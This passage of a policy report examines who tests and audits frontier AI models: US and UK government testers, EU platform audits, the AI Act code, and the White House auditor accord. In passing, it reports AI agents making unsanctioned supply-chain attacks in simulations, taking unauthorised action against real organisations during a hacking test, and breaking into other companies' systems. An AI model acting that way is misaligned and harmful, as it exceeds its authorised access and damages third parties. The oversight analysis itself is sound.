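Ease of access is another possible explanation, besides national rivalry. Anyone can download the models that DeepSeek releases and test them without permission, whereas most of the leading American models are available only through their developers. METR's three reports without company involvement were also about Chinese models, and METR doesn't answer to a government. The administration has not consistently publicised the faults of Chinese models either. Its 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of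 whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. But in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest evaluations.

While CAISI's own reports are on hold, a private partner has published a test. In October Scale AI, now about half owned by Meta, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If agencies use DualChem to judge models from Meta or its rivals, Meta's stake in Scale will create a conflict of interest in government testing.

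#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also be in a dispute with a company whose models it tests. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web. In August, another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

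CAISI is separate from the Pentagon, but both answer to the same president. If CAISI published a harsh report on Claude now, Anthropic's supporters would suspect revenge, while a favourable report would be awkward for the government's lawyers. CAISI would therefore have trouble appearing independent either way, however honest its staff were. Anthropic also has to decide whether to give unreleased models, perhaps with their safeguards removed, to a government it is fighting in court.

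The best-documented consequence of the administration's hostility to Anthropic is Burns's removal as head of CAISI, which Transformer attributes partly to that hostility. Transformer describes no test that CAISI skipped or altered because of the dispute. CAISI seems to have kept testing Anthropic's models, including one it examined days before export controls took the model offline, though the results apparently had little influence on that decision. The lack of reported interference is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble noticing if politics had changed a CAISI report while the reports stay secret.

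### Unwelcome findings that AISI has published

AISI has continued to publish, including results uncomfortable for developers. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. AISI also disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

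The report shows that AISI can publish an alarming result about a leading American developer. It is weaker evidence that AISI would contradict a developer, because OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk and AISI agreed.

An AISI post from September is better evidence of independence. In it, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. No company would want customers to read that its new model behaves worse than its old ones. AISI was later still able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so OpenAI evidently kept cooperating after the post was published.

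AISI has also disclosed a failure of its own. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report and later a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. AISI deserves credit for publishing these, but it was reviewing its own conduct as well as the model's, and a public tester needs outside scrutiny of such incidents as much as a developer does.

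Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI, and none to CAISI, in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. This may reflect CAISI's small budget and classified work more than the skill of its staff, whom Transformer rates among the best technical people in Washington.

### What legal powers would change

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to hand over a model or fix the problems they find. Refusing them is still riskier than refusing METR. A government that can use export controls to take a company's models offline, as the United States did with Mythos and Fable, has a lot of leverage even when its requests are voluntary. But CAISI does not control that leverage, and the officials who do may use it for reasons unrelated to test results.

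The American car safety regulator is in a much stronger position. It crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers. A tester with powers like these could examine a model that its developer would rather hide, and take as long as it needed.

Compulsion may discourage the voluntary help AISI needs. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer which tests they found most revealing. A developer that expects a fine may answer each question as narrowly as its lawyers allow. The car regulator needs less of this help because it can run a crash test without advice from the manufacturer's engineers.

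Legal power over developers would not protect a tester from its own government either. A White House that can remove a director after four days could do the same to the head of a powerful regulator, and would be more tempted to. To guard against this, a law would need to protect the director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding and require the tester to publish its conclusions. AISI's summary of the public testers' first joint guidance, issued by a network with members in Europe, Asia, Africa, North America and Australia, covers how to choose, run and compare tests, but not how to keep politics out of them.

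Congress has considered a more modest step, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish CAISI, but according to Transformer, the bill would mainly let CAISI continue its current work with more stability. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should have more authority and move out of NIST.

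## European rules on independent audits and external evaluators

Britain and the United States test AI models under agreements that developers can decline. The European Union has written outside assessment into law, with stricter rules for online platforms than for AI models. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Its AI Act relies mainly on a voluntary code for outside evaluations, but also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test models itself.

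The platform audits have the longest record, with reports going back to 2024. They show how audits work when the law requires a company to hire an assessor but lets it choose which one.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each company pays for its own audit. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets three specific limits on who may do the work:

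- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The auditor must not have audited the company under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
- The fee must not depend on the result.

The limit on other services is similar to the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it covers only services related to the audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed rules, still allows the firm that checks a company's accounts to do its DSA audit. That firm could lose both fees if it upsets the client. The ten-year cap prevents a company from keeping a lenient auditor indefinitely, but the company can still replace a strict one after a single year. The ban on result-based fees, like Apollo's similar rule, doesn't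 stop an auditor from wanting to please the client in the hope of repeat business.

Before it hires an auditor, the company must also check that the auditor is independent of it. Article 37 creates no body to inspect the auditors' work afterwards.

Once hired, though, a DSA auditor has rights that METR and Apollo lack. The company must give the auditor all the data it needs, along with access to staff, premises and systems for testing, and may not influence its methods or conclusions. The company can remove confidential material from the public report, but not from the version that goes to the Commission. The contract must be annexed to the report, as it is in BDO (2025), the accounting firm's audit of the social network X. AI developers, by contrast, usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

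### Audits against the company's own definitions

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's biggest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The reports were published in late 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examined most of them and found that the auditors rarely decided for themselves what the law required.

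In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied its criteria from the wording of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel thought this surprisingly generous to offenders, but found no case where EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

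The Commission's rules partly encourage this, because they require auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses. Holznagel argues that the company's benchmarks can determine how to measure compliance but not what the law means. If they did determine its meaning, the auditor would check only whether the company follows its own reading of the law. An auditor of an AI developer would have the same problem if it judged the developer solely against the developer's own safety policy.

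Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. These include the recommender systems that select what users see, which are behind many of the harms the Act is meant to reduce.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors checked the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They trace the problem to techniques that accountants developed for fairly static systems, where a control that works on the day of the audit will probably still work the next day. A recommender system keeps changing and treats each user differently. They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them.

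Without such tests, an auditor may have to rely on the platform's own explanations, which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos to accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos, TikTok's reason was "You commented on similar videos".

Other studies of the first round reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all nineteen reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms were audited on their duty to let influencers label paid content. All eight passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and some checked more rigorously than others. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) concluded that the value of an audit depends on which firm does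 it and how that firm defines key terms. None of these studies had an equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks, so they show that the methods were weak but not how often the verdicts were wrong.

#### Where auditors do fail platforms

Auditors often give negative opinions, even though the company they audit chooses and pays them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round. Nineteen had a negative overall opinion, two had a favourable one, and two had none. But a platform can get a negative overall opinion even if it meets nearly all its obligations. Auditors fully approved 79% of individual obligations, approved another 15% with comments, and failed only 6%, down from 11% the year before.

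Platforms most often failed the concrete duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative verdict on this duty in 43% of the reports, but gave no negative verdicts on recommender systems. Platforms may find some duties easier than others, but the pattern is also what we would expect if auditors are strict where the law gives them a clear test and cautious where they would have to defend their own judgement.

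KPMG describes the drop in negative verdicts as a steady improvement, but it is one of the auditors, so it is partly describing its own industry. Its percentages also appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, an auditor who withholds a verdict on a platform's weakest point makes the average look better.

### X replaces a critical auditor

In the first round, X hired FTI Consulting rather than one of the big accounting firms. FTI was the only auditor to give a negative verdict on a platform's compliance with its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes one of the failures FTI found, in which X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but never produced it.

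X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It argued that the European Commission was already investigating the same subject and might disagree with FTI. X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round of audits.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises that auditors should often give no conclusion on an obligation the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round of audits, auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risks at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and BDO later did the same at X.

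The group's argument is weak. The Act calls for the auditor's own opinion, and somebody else could always know more. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip an obligation for this reason. Under this practice, auditors also scrutinize a platform less once the regulator suspects it of breaking the law, and this can last for years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and two years later had still not decided the part about systemic risks.

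X's change of auditor looks a lot like auditor shopping. X may have had other reasons, and Albert notes that some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. X still received a negative overall opinion after the change. KPMG attributes this to the number of investigations the Commission had open, and says the second audit contained no negative verdict on any individual obligation. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same situation by giving no overall opinion.

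The Act protects readers from the worst effects of auditor shopping by requiring platforms to publish every audit. X could replace FTI but could not hide FTI's report, so anyone can compare it with the new auditor's. This protection depends on platforms complying, and by December 2025 Temu, an online marketplace, and XNXX, a pornography site, had not published their first audits.

### What follows a negative audit

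A company whose audit is less than fully positive has one month to respond with a plan. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and sets out any alternative measures.

Pornhub's case shows that an auditor can do little when a company refuses to change. Pornhub will not introduce age checks across its whole site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this reasoning. In the third round, which was still coming out in December 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub kept its policy, though it also kept FTI as its auditor after a bad report. Losing X as a client evidently did not make FTI more lenient.

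Only a regulator can force a platform to change. KPMG counted 15 Commission investigations under the Digital Services Act by January 2026, three of which had ended. Two led to binding promises by the company, and the third led to the first fine, in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million for poor advertising transparency and misleading verification badges. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Albert writes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, though the audits can inform them. So it's hard to tell how much the audits contribute to enforcement.

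OpenAI will soon have to pay for one of these audits. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, with the extra duties applying by January 2027. Under the Commission's audit rules, OpenAI's auditor would have about a year from then to complete the first report. The audit will cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It will deal with risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, but it is not designed to establish whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks.

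### The Code of Practice for AI models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the most demanding ones apply to the few companies that build the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives those companies a way to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act, but can show compliance by other means.

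The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes an early draft of the Code, in which signatories would have promised to arrange enough independent testing before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the draft would have involved the regulator directly. In the final Code, signatories promise to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, unless one of two exemptions applies.

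According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. These requirements protect the developer's secrets and the quality of the work. The evaluators are also supposed to be independent, but unlike the DSA, the requirements set no limits on fees, other services or length of service, so a fee from the developer would presumably not disqualify an evaluator.

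#### The two exemptions

A developer does not need an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe" to another model that has already been shown to comply. The developer bases this comparison partly on benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The exemption is sensible for a small update, since repeating a full assessment would waste scarce evaluators' time. It should rarely cover a model that is much more capable than its predecessors. But the developer is the first to judge whether its model qualifies, and a benchmark can miss a new danger it wasn't designed to measure.

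The other exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the Code, the developer should search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. An exemption like this is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators. But the developer sets the terms. If it allows three days of testing and demands a veto over publication, a careful evaluator may decline, and the developer could then report that it found nobody suitable. A public call that states the terms makes this harder to do unnoticed.

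#### How much access is enough

The Code's examples of access go well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. They include the model's chain of thought, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and some of the internal calculations behind its answers. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

These are examples, though, and the general requirement is only for "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. The paper suggests what each phrase could mean:

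| Wording in the Code | Proposed level of access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Ask the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about it | A minor update or a model that poses little risk |
| State of the art | See some of the model's internal workings and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| More innovative | See all of its internal workings, with the ability to train it further | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

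If this reading is right, a developer could sometimes satisfy the Code by giving evaluators access not much deeper than a paying customer's. Deeper access also carries risks, because an evaluator who can study the inside of a model may learn trade secrets or ways around its safeguards and leak them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as restricted accounts and secure reading rooms.

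#### Who has signed, and what they have done

The Code's signatories include Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to a Commission page quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers external evaluators. Anthropic has also signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A task force of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to ensure that companies apply the Code consistently.

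There is little public evidence on compliance, and the evidence on testing time is not encouraging. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. A year later, after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. These cases show that signing the Code has not reliably given evaluators 20 days for testing. They don't prove that either developer broke the Code, since 20 days is a suggestion and other evaluators may have had longer.

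Signatories of the Code send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish them in full. Readers may therefore not be able to tell whether a model had no external evaluation because it qualified as "similarly safe", because no suitable evaluator was available, or because the developer ignored the Code. DSA auditors, by contrast, have to explain in their reports why they could not audit something.

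### The Commission's own evaluations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, get access to their models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers apply whether or not a company signed the Code.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has requested is not enough. The Office can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may request access through a programming interface (API) or other technical means, and may also request source code.

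Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate general-purpose models. They must have relevant expertise, be able to work carefully and objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This independence requirement is stricter than the one in Article 37 of the DSA, which covers only the audited company and others connected to it. Panel members must also publish a declaration of their interests, and the AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest. Article 92 sets no cooling-off period for people who have recently left a developer.

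A strict reading of "any provider" would exclude many of the people who know the most. It might disqualify Apollo for its fees and METR for its free tokens, even though METR already helps the AI Office under contract. The Commission may then have trouble finding people who can test the newest models well.

| | DSA audit | Evaluation under the Code | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | The platform | The developer | The Commission |
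| Who pays | The platform | The developer and the evaluator decide | The Commission |
| Who can compel access | The auditor has a legal right to it, which the Commission can enforce | The evaluator cannot, but the Commission can demand access for itself | The Commission |

OpenAI is subject to all three arrangements because it has signed the Code and the DSA covers ChatGPT. It will choose its own auditor under the DSA and its own evaluators under the Code, but it cannot choose the Commission's experts and risks a penalty if it refuses them.

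The developer therefore loses much of its control when the Commission evaluates a model, but these evaluations depend on the Commission's willingness to act. Albert describes the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk as slow and cautious, partly because the Commission expects a hostile reaction from some American technology companies and the Trump administration. Most leading AI developers are also American, so the Commission could face similar pressure when it decides whose model to evaluate.

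## The White House accord and American laws on outside auditors

Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors, and California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to describe the outside assessments they arrange. Congress also has a proposal for licensed verifiers. No federal body in the United States has powers like the European Commission's to evaluate a model and fine a developer that refuses.

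### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of checks:

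- The company's own controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in hacking and in biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

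The accord itself had no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor has no deadline for finishing its work.

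Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He used to chair the SEC, which oversees the body that inspects American accounting firms, so he is very familiar with a much stricter system of auditor independence.

### What the accord leaves to the companies

The accord has no rules on who may be an auditor. Under its third layer, a company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The companies agreed to "hire" one in the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under either wording the company chooses the auditor, and "hire" suggests that it also pays, though METR, which charges nothing, could presumably do the job too. Neither wording limits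 the auditor's fees or other business with the company, or stops the company from replacing an auditor it dislikes.

Independent directors could in principle choose the auditor. For an American company's accounts, a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor. Under the accord, however, the board committee only has to receive the auditor's reports, and it need not meet until a month after the hiring deadline. At many of the six companies, managers may well choose the first auditor before the committee has met.

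Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company sets those intentions, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak monitoring system works as intended. European platform audits have had a similar problem. The December statement describes a broader job for the auditor, which is to "monitor model safety". Taken literally, that would mean testing the models as well as the controls, but a company that preferred the narrower job could point to the accord.

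The dates make this worse, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, which they will write themselves. An auditor that starts in December could easily help draft the standards in January and then judge the company against them in the spring, which accountants would call a self-review threat.

#### Who sees the result

None of the four layers involves public disclosure. The auditor reports to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds. If the committee does nothing, the accord names no one else for the auditor to report to.

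The public deadline may still help readers a little. Once all six companies have said that they hired auditors, a company that publishes nothing while its rivals publish favourable reports will look as if it is hiding something. But because the audits have no completion deadline, the company can say for a long time that its audit is still under way.

A company that ignores the accord breaks no new rule. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses. If a company advertised an independent audit and never had one, it might be deceiving its customers, and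 the Commission could perhaps bring a case, even though the president had just praised the company for policing itself.

The White House's December announcement, as The Jerusalem Post reported it, named no auditors. Because the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, Anthropic could perhaps count METR or Accenture, and OpenAI could count the assessors already in its offices. Counting Apollo would be a generous reading, because its work at OpenAI covers too little to show whether the company's controls work throughout.

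### Auditors who want rules for auditors

The most detailed criticism of the accord has come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and customers could not easily tell the difference.

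Desai worries about firms that judge controls they helped to design, and about favourable reports that leave the biggest risks out of scope. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, record how they deal with conflicts of interest, use defined criteria, and submit to outside checks on the quality of their work.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, also wants the accord to include rules for auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who would undercut them. Gujarat's cheap pollution audits show that undercutting is a real danger.

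Both firms would gain from such rules. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, as a note above Desai's article discloses. If every developer had to use an accredited firm, Schellman would have more customers and fewer competitors. The competitors shut out would include research groups like METR and Apollo, which know far more about how models deceive their testers than most accounting or security firms do. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

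The conflict of interest is a good reason to be wary of the particular rules these firms propose, but it doesn't affect their main complaint, which anyone can check against the accord. People with nothing to sell have asked for similar limits. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which more than 100 people signed, appeared 11 days before the accord, so the White House and the companies could have drawn on its short list of conditions. The letter also asks developers to bring in several assessors with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree, while the accord requires only one assessor.

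### The case for starting without a law

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the signing that the accord "is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

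The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. Congress is at an impasse, and California's legislature once considered an audit requirement that would not have taken effect until 2030. If even two or three of the six companies commission serious audits this winter, legislators will learn things about cost, access and disputes that they could not learn from a draft bill.

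Defenders of a voluntary approach also argue that rules go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional AI task force's proposals obsolete, and that agreement was "elusive", according to Duball. Trump said that the models' complexity makes it very hard for outsiders to examine them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

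These arguments are reasonable for technical standards, since a legal limit on a model's score in a hacking test might be useless within a year, but they are much weaker for conflicts of interest. A rule that the auditor may not also be the company's consultant doesn't depend on how the models work, and accountants have been subject to a version of it since 2002. The companies could have included such a rule in the accord without waiting for Congress or slowing any research.

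Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm from AI. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems largely because the developers disclosed it. Anthropic found its first three cases only months later, when it went back through its records. No outside institution had the job of finding them. An auditor hired under the accord might find such a case, but would report it to the developer's own board.

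### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

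SB 53 requires companies to describe their use of outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use assessors in any particular way. A developer that hardly used them could apparently comply by saying so. The law has no test of independence and no rule on who pays the assessors. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what kind of information is missing and why.

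A mid-2025 draft of the bill would have required large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2030, to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have required developers to have annual audits from 2026 and publish a redacted copy of each report. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their uses were.

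New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The first version required an annual third-party audit, but legislators dropped this before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. That regulator already supervises banks and insurers, so the office may be more used than most AI assessors to dealing with companies that don't want oversight.

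Neither law gives a company a legal reward for passing an outside assessment. That limits how many companies will seek one, but it also means a developer doesn't gain a defence in court by finding a lenient assessor.

By the end of 2026 the companies had promised the White House an outside auditor, which both state legislatures had decided not to require. Unlike the state laws, the accord carries no fines. A developer could make part of the accord enforceable by including it in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, which requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. A promise in that framework of an annual audit by a firm with no other business with the developer would be enforceable, though the law does not require developers to make one.

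### Licensed verifiers

Some legislators want the government to license private organisations, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check developers. The government would set the goals, and the IVOs would work out how to test whether developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed an early form of the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

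The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Congress has not passed. According to Freedman and Hadfield, licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. That is a much better question than whether the company's controls work as intended, because a weak framework would fail even if the company followed it perfectly. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such verifiers.

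Freedman and Hadfield compare their verifiers with the institutions that check aircraft makers, drug companies and company accounts. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of these checks depend partly on the companies being checked. Public companies can't give themselves a clean audit, as Freedman and Hadfield say, but they choose and pay the firm that audits them. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft, an arrangement that was heavily criticized after two 737 MAX crashes.

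Freedman and Hadfield also praise the bill for creating a market in verification, and name METR, Apollo, security companies and big audit firms as organisations with the relevant skills. A market would probably attract the experts that the field lacks, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose among the licensed verifiers. They don't discuss who would choose or pay the verifier, which conflicts of interest would disqualify it, or whether a company that passed would gain any protection in court.

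Developers are also trying to shape federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. That week, Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. A developer that helps write the rules for verifiers could influence every later assessment without pressuring any individual assessor.

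California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, but it stalled in the state senate that year. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, after considering their staff, plans and independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could also have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence or certified a model that then caused significant harm.

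In return, a developer whose model had a certificate would have had an affirmative defence if someone sued it over an injury or property damage. An affirmative defence, if the defendant proves it, defeats a claim even when the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a person injured by a certified model could have lost the case because of the certificate.

### How a legal reward favours a lenient verifier

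Suppose a developer has an unsafe model, and a certificate would save it $100 million in damages. A strict verifier passes 20% of unsafe models and a lenient one passes 70%, the same error rates as in the example at the start of this report. The certificate is then worth $20 million on average if the developer goes to the strict verifier and $70 million if it goes to the lenient one. In general, the most it should pay extra for leniency is

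(value of the certificate) × (lenient pass rate − strict pass rate)

or $50 million here. If the certificate brought only good publicity worth $5 million, the figure would be $2.5 million. A developer with a safe model has no reason to pay extra, because both verifiers pass 95% of safe models. The demand for leniency therefore comes from the developers that most need a strict verifier.

A legal defence based on certification also weakens the penalty a verifier faces for a bad reputation. Customers can ignore a certificate from a verifier known to pass everyone, which reduces its publicity value, but a court that has to accept certificates from any approved verifier can't discount it. Bond ratings had the same problem before 2008 because capital rules for banks relied on them.

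There is still a case for offering some reward, because developers will not volunteer for a demanding assessment that brings them only cost and embarrassment. They also have good reason to want protection in court. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned potential investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. A weaker reward might be enough, such as a certificate that only creates a presumption that the developer was careful. An injured person could still win by showing that the verifier had been lax. Under ordinary negligence law, a company can already offer an audit as evidence of care, though the court may not accept it.

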